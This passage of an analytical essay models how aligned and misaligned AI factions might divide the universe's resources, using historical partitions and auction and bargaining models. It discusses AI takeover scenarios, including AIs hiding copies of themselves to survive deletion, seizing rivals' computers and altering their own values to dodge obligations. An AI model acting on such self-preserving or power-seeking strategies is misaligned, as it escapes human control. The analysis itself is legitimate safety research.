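| Power | Land taken in 1772 (square kilometres) | People living there | Share of Poland's land after all three partitions | Share of its people |
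|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 92,000 | 1.3 million | 62% | 45% |
| Austria | 82,000 | 2.6 million | 18% | 32% |
| Prussia | 36,000 | 0.6 million | 20% | 23% |

Russia, Prussia and Austria took unequal amounts of land from Poland in 1772, and they wanted different things from it. Prussia's share was the smallest, but it connected Prussia's separate territories and gave the country control of the river trade that carried most of Poland's exports. Russia already had great influence over all of Poland, and by agreeing to the partition it gave up some of that influence to avoid a war with Austria.

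The powers avoided fighting each other over Poland, but they excluded it from the bargain. A proportional division among the three powers and Poland might have left Poland with a small state. Instead, it got nothing and disappeared from the map until 1918, apart from some smaller, less independent successor states.

Poland tried to recover. In 1788 its parliament voted to build an army of 100,000, in 1790 it signed a defensive alliance with Prussia, and in 1791 it adopted a stronger constitution. Russia invaded in 1792, before the reforms had made Poland much stronger. Prussia refused to help its ally and took a share of Polish land the following year. An aligned minority could face both dangers. Rivals have the most reason to attack while it is growing but still weak, and an ally may gain more by joining them.

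Poland is an extreme case, and other small states have survived between great powers. In the 1830s the major European powers agreed to keep Belgium independent and neutral, partly because none wanted another to have it. Rivalry among strong factions can therefore either protect a weak faction or lead the strong ones to divide it. Protection is more likely if each strong faction fears that another will take the whole of the weak one, and less likely if they can easily agree on how to share it.

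### How AI factions differ from human groups

Human groups usually need each other's labour. The powers that divided Poland gained taxpayers, farmers and soldiers along with the land, so they had good reason to keep the population alive. A government that defeats rebels still needs people to work in the rebels' region. A misaligned AI faction that could build its own workers would have no such reason to leave anything to a defeated rival or to the people that rival served.

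AIs, unlike people, can also copy themselves, so the relative sizes of their factions could change quickly. The Tutsi guarantee in Burundi could work for years partly because the sizes of the two main groups hardly change. A party's seat count also usually stays about the same until the next election. If an AI faction could double its numbers in a month by acquiring more chips, a fixed share of seats or territory would soon stop matching its power. The factions would have to renegotiate much more often than people do, and each negotiation could fail.

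Finally, human groups can rarely eliminate a rival completely. In Walter's account, the losing side in most civil wars historically faced political defeat, expulsion or extermination, but survivors and sympathisers often remained. Kreutz found that new rebellions were more common after victories than after peace agreements. An AI faction could delete a rival by seizing every computer that held a copy of it, and that possibility would make total victory more attractive than it usually is for people. But an AI that expected to lose could hide copies of itself in advance, and a single surviving copy might rebuild the faction. A winner that couldn't be sure of finding every copy would have a reason to offer its rival a deal.

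## From a share of resources to a share of value

Even if the factions agree to divide everything in exact proportion to their power, and the division lasts, an aligned faction with a tenth of the resources could end up with half of the achievable value or almost none. The result depends on what the other factions want and on how closely the aligned faction's values match human ones.

### When most AIs are easily satisfied

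In the model of bodhisattvas and rivals described earlier, most powerholders belong to neither group. Forethought calls them "easygoers" because their wants have diminishing returns. They might want the Milky Way to contain a pleasant society, but they don't care much about the rest of the universe.

The same model can describe 100 AIs with equal resources. Ten are aligned and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. Ten are rivals that want the same galaxies for something incompatible, and 80 are easygoers. Each AI has one unit of money to spend in an auction of all the galaxies. The easygoers spend their 80 units on the Milky Way and its neighbours. The aligned group and the rival group each spend 10 units on the remaining galaxies, so each gets half of them. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, according to *No easy eutopia*, so each of these two groups ends up with very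 nearly half of the total.

The result doesn't depend on the auction. If each AI started with 1 percent of every galaxy, the easygoers would trade their shares of distant galaxies for shares of nearby ones, and the aligned AIs and the rivals would have equal amounts to offer them.

If value is linear in resources, the value share is again B/(B + R), where B is now the aligned AIs' resources and R is the rivals' resources.

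| Aligned AIs | Rivals | Easygoers | Aligned faction's value share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 89 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 50% |
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 10% |

When all 90 others are rivals, none of them will trade away distant galaxies for little in return, and the aligned faction gets only its proportional tenth of the value. In this model, a proportional split is therefore the aligned faction's worst case.

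Adding more AIs from the same mixture makes the outcome more predictable. Suppose each AI independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned and a 10 percent chance of being a rival. Any AI that competes for distant galaxies is then equally likely to be either, so the aligned share averages half for any number of competitors above zero. The average is lower in a small population only because there may be no competitors, and then the distant galaxies go to waste.

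| Number of AIs | Average value share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30 points |
| 10 | 45% | 39 points |
| 100 | 50% | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 50% | 4 points |

More AIs can also lower the average share if a single one could reduce the value to zero. Forethought considers adding such "destroyers" to the model, for example an actor that values expanding through space as fast as possible, however wasteful that is. If each AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a destroyer, the average share is 45 percent with 1,000 AIs but 18 percent with 10,000. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one actor could do so much damage, since the others would probably anticipate the danger and demand safeguards.

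### Will misaligned AIs be easygoers or rivals?

Developers may have some influence over this. Redwood Research suggests that developers consider satisfying an AI's unintended wants when these take few resources to satisfy, as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously, because refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative relationship into a hostile one.

Forethought also proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns to resources, whatever their final goals are. The AI mentioned earlier that would cooperate for about $394 would need a wage of only around 10 cents a day. If the constant that sets its caution were 10,000 times smaller, it would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. That could still be cheap for a superintelligence's work, and it's tiny compared with half the universe. So the training could miss its target by a wide margin and still produce easygoers.

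Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested a way of doing this. They wrote descriptions of a cautious but not timid agent, which would take a guaranteed $40 over a 50 percent chance of $100, but would take a 75 percent chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5. They then trained two Gemma models and two Qwen models to act as if they had this character. All four could act this way when the description was in their instructions. After training without the description, the Gemma models nearly matched that performance on the main test, while the Qwen models improved much less.

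The training also had side effects. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it would still take a good bet, and all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. A harder problem is that the caution has to hold for gambles over the whole universe, but developers can afford to train AIs only on small ones, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* points out.

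Easygoers may also turn into rivals as they get richer. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that rich actors satisfy the wants with quickly diminishing returns, then spend nearly everything else on the want whose returns diminish most slowly. For example, an AI might mostly want high scores but also slightly prefer that more copies of itself exist. It would look easily satisfied while resources are scarce, but once its scores were secure, it would spend further resources on making copies. If all 80 easygoers in the example had a want like this, the aligned share would drop from 50 percent to 10 percent.

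The aligned faction should therefore try to buy distant resources early, while the others still care more about what is nearby. The essay makes a similar point about bargaining. People who bargain before they are rich might be content with goods they soon have enough of, but would be much harder to satisfy later.

Estimates of how common rivals will be are mostly guesswork. The essay's rough guess, which is about people rather than AIs, is that altruists will be about ten times as common among those with linear wants as in the whole population. On that guess, if 1 percent of people were altruists of the right kind, they would get about 10 percent of the distant resources before any further trade.

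### Gains from trade

A collector with a modest fortune could buy most of the world's Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait, because few of the current owners want them as much as the collector does. The auction works for the same reason. *Convergence and Compromise* uses "moral trade" to mean a trade in which at least one side aims to make the world better by its own standards. For example, Annie might agree to stop littering if Bob starts recycling, because Bob cares more about litter and Annie cares more about recycling.

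Trade is harder when both factions have linear wants and value every galaxy equally. They can still gain if they find a use of resources that is good by both standards. If one faction cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, for example, they could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. The table assumes that the aligned faction starts with a tenth of the resources and one rival has the rest. It shows the most the aligned faction could get without leaving the rival worse off.

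| Value of the shared use to each side, compared with its favourite use | Most the aligned faction could get |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 95% | 95% |

In the 80 percent row, half of everything goes to the shared use and half to the rival's favourite use. The rival gets 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as before, and the aligned faction gets 0.4. The rival will want some of the gain, and Nash's rule would give the aligned faction 25 percent.

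This kind of trade can at most double what two equal factions get, because each already has half the resources. It helps both only if each values the shared use more than half as much as its favourite. A faction with a tenth of the resources could in principle get almost ten times as much. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, though, factions with linear wants probably won't often find a shared use that is good enough. The best way to produce bliss may be a very particular kind of mind, and the best way to produce something else may be a very particular machine, with nothing that does both well.

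Parties with similar values can have less to trade than parties with different ones. Two people who care about worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Two AIs might likewise agree that minds matter most but disagree about which minds, and would then compete for the same resources.

### Goods that many factions want a little

A large group with linear wants can gain much more from cooperating than two factions can. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as "consensium", an invented name for something that everyone values, and none cares about other people's simulations. If they act separately, they all make simulations of themselves. If they all switch to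 consensium, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards.

In general, the switch is worthwhile if the number of participants multiplied by the relative value of the shared good is greater than 1. Suppose the 90 rivals in the earlier example all have different goals, but each also values human flourishing 2 percent as much as its own goal. If every rival devotes its resources to human flourishing, each gets 90 × 0.02 = 1.8 units of value, compared with 1 from pursuing its own goal. All the resources would then go to what the aligned faction wants, although it controls only a tenth of them. If the rivals valued human flourishing only 1 percent as much as their own goals, each would get 0.9 from switching and would have no reason to do it.

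Even in the first case, each rival would rather let the others contribute. If it keeps its own resources while the other 89 contribute, it gets 1 + 89 × 0.02 = 2.78 instead of 1.8. Governments usually deal with this problem by taxing everyone. Forethought is less hopeful about voluntary contracts, because an AI could avoid contributing by changing itself so that it no longer valued the shared good. Taxation would need an authority that all the factions obeyed, and a peaceful division into independent territories might not provide one.

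The deal also requires the rivals to have different goals. If the 90 rivals were copies of one AI that wanted paperclips to exist, each would already value the paperclips that the others made, so none would have a reason to switch to something it valued 2 percent as much. A single misaligned bloc is therefore worse for human values than many separate factions, even if the bloc has no more resources than the factions combined.

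Smaller coalitions could also get in the way. Suppose 30 of the rivals came from the same developer and shared another goal that each valued 20 percent as much as its own. Cooperating on that goal would give each of them 30 × 0.2 = 6 units, more than the 1.8 from human flourishing. The aligned faction might even dislike what such a coalition used its resources for. Forethought's human examples include punishing wrongdoers excessively and leaving huge regions of space as nature reserves. Forethought doesn't expect such harms to outweigh the benefits of coordination, because most people's values aren't directly opposed, but that is less reassuring about AIs whose goals have nothing to do with human ones.

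Some preferences rule out these gains. Many people seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. An AI with such preferences would devote the same fraction of its resources to human flourishing whether 90 other AIs did the same or none did.

### What happens in other factions' territory

So far, anything a misaligned faction does with its own galaxies has counted as worthless to humans, but it could be much worse. For example, a faction might run its industry on digital workers that suffer, just because they took slightly fewer resources to build.

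Let s be the aligned faction's share of the resources, and let d be how bad a unit of resources is under the rival's control, relative to how good it is under the aligned faction's. If value is linear in resources, the total value is s − d(1 − s).

| Harm per unit of the rival's resources (d) | Total if the aligned share is 10% | Total if it is 50% | Share needed for a total of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
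| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.475 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.40 | 17% |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0 | 50% |

If aligned AIs controlled a tenth of the galaxies and a misaligned rival controlled the rest, the harm would outweigh the good even if each of the rival's galaxies were only a fifth as bad as an aligned galaxy is good.

The aligned faction could give its rival resources to stop causing harm. Suppose d is 0.05, and designing workers that don't suffer would take 1 percent of the rival's resources. The aligned faction could cover this with 0.9 percent of the total, which would leave it with 9.1 percent and no harm to subtract, compared with 5.5 percent without the deal. *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that a minority that cares about digital minds will be able to make deals like this when the improvement takes few resources from everyone else. But rewarding restraint also gives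 a rival a reason to threaten harm it would not otherwise have caused.

Misaligned factions may also object to what happens in aligned territory. A faction that wanted space left untouched would regard every inhabited galaxy as a loss. If each side objects to what the other does with its territory, they have less room to bargain. In the earlier example with one-in-ten odds, the aligned faction would accept 8 percent or more of the resources, and its rival would let it have up to 15 percent. If each side instead considers the other's galaxies as bad as its own are good, losing a galaxy hurts twice as much, because the side loses something good and gets something bad. The costs of war stay the same, so each side will give up only half as much to avoid them, and the range shrinks to between 9 and 12.5 percent.

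Easygoers can also cause trouble if they have even a mild opinion about distant galaxies. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that under majority rule, a majority could ban something it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. If the 80 easygoers in the auction example voted to leave distant space empty, the aligned faction would lose nearly all of its 50 percent over a choice that hardly matters to the easygoers.

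On some moral views, a rival could prevent most of the achievable value by filling a tiny part of its territory with terrible things. *No easy eutopia* describes a view that adds up good and bad things separately, with diminishing returns to each. It assumes that a utopia around a single star would already achieve at least half of all possible good. One star system's worth of terrible things would then do at least half of all possible harm. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could therefore miss out on more than half of the achievable value because one star system was terrible, even if all the others were wonderful.

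### When the aligned faction's values are slightly wrong

The aligned faction may also fail to turn its own share into value. Many people who work on AI safety worry that human value is fragile, meaning that a powerful AI pursuing a slightly wrong version of it would produce a future worth almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky used "fragile" this way in 2009.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves several versions of this claim. In its simplest example, an AI controls two railway switches, which have four possible combinations of settings. People rate three of the outcomes 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, 0. The AI agrees with the first three ratings but rates the crash 1. A test that tolerates disagreement about one outcome in four would pass this AI, which would then cause the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million combinations,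 and a single wrong rating could still lead the AI to cause a crash.

The result is stronger when the world varies continuously. However small an error a test allows, some AI could pass it and still steer the world to the worst possible state. Its values could match human values almost everywhere but spike narrowly at the outcome people most want to avoid. An AI that searches hard enough for the outcome it values most will find that spike.

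An AI can also go wrong while caring about everything people care about. Suppose there are two good things, a and b, and people value them at 2a + b while the AI values them at a + 2b. If resources can produce one unit of either, or any mixture that adds up to one, the AI makes only b, and people get a value of 1 when they could have had 2. If the options instead lie on the quarter circle a² + b² = 1, mixtures produce more in total, so the AI makes some of both and people get 80 percent of the most they could have had. The damage therefore depends on what is physically possible as well as on how far the AI's values are from people's.

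These proofs show that disastrous near-matches exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the AI with the narrow spike as unnatural, and expect most AIs that pass a demanding test to be well aligned. They also suggest building AIs that don't search so hard for the best outcome. A "quantilizer", for example, picks at random from the top fraction of its options. If the railway AI picked at random from its top half, it would cause the crash half the time and choose the best outcome otherwise, so the average value would be 0.45 instead of 0. But such an AI may lose to competitors that search harder.

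If value is linear in resources, an aligned faction that holds a tenth of the resources and uses them 80 percent as well as possible would achieve 8 percent of the possible value. *No easy eutopia* suggests that the loss could be far greater, because the best uses of resources may be many times better than good ones. If the best use were 100 times as good as pleasant, ordinary civilisations, a faction that filled its tenth with them would achieve only 0.1 percent of the possible value.

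Fragility also means that an AI whose values are close to human ones may still be a rival rather than an easygoer. It may see a future that people consider perfect as nearly worthless, and want all the galaxies for its own version.

Having many slightly wrong AIs could help if they cooperate, but not if each pursues its own goals in its own territory. Suppose ten AIs, each with one unit of resources, give a weight of 1 to an odd goal of their own and 0.3 to human values, which they all share. Alone, each would spend everything on its odd goal and get 1 unit of value. If they all served human values instead, each would get 10 × 0.3 = 3 units, so they should prefer that. This works only if their odd goals differ. If similar training gave them all the same one, they would agree to pursue that instead.

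### A modest share or a gamble

*No easy eutopia* considers a choice between a guaranteed utopia limited to the solar system and a 0.001 percent chance of a nearly perfect future across the universe, with extinction otherwise. If value is linear in resources, the gamble is vastly better, since even the Milky Way contains only one 20-billionth of the resources within reach. Many people find that conclusion fanatical, which is one reason to think value has an upper limit.

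Suppose 1 percent of the resources is enough to achieve 90 percent of the possible value. An aligned faction should then prefer a guaranteed 1 percent of the resources to an 89 percent chance of getting all of them. If value were instead linear in resources, the faction should prefer even a 2 percent chance of getting all of them to the guaranteed 1 percent.

An upper limit on value doesn't always favour the guarantee. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, anything that starts on Earth barely changes the total. Over such a small range, a curve with diminishing returns is almost straight, so the faction should choose as if value were linear. A modest share gets most of the value only if the limit applies to what Earth's own civilisation adds.

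*The Saturation View* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) presents a theory that gives another reason for diminishing returns, which is that a life adds less value if many similar lives already exist. A faction with a tenth of the universe could then achieve much more than a tenth of the value by creating a wide variety of lives, though how much more depends on how quickly the value of adding similar lives falls.

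The harm a rival would do with its territory can also affect whether an aligned faction should prefer a proportional split or a lottery with the same odds. If good and bad both count linearly, the two options have the same average value, however harmful the rival is. But suppose the value of good things is capped at 1 and that of bad things at −1, and a small territory is enough to nearly reach either limit, as in the view that one bad star system could spoil an otherwise good universe. If the rival would fill any territory it got with terrible things, a split brings nearly all the possible good and nearly all the possible bad, for a total of about zero. A lottery that the aligned faction has a 90 percent chance of winning is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the faction should choose the lottery. With a 10 percent chance, the lottery is worth −0.8, so it should accept the split.

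An aligned faction that doesn't know whether value is linear in resources could ask for a guaranteed 1 percent and a one-in-eleven chance of winning the other 99 percent, instead of a guaranteed tenth. It would still get a tenth of the resources on average, so if value is linear, it would lose nothing in expectation. If 1 percent of the resources is enough for 90 percent of the value, it would be sure of getting at least that much value. A rival with linear returns should find this deal as good as a guaranteed split.
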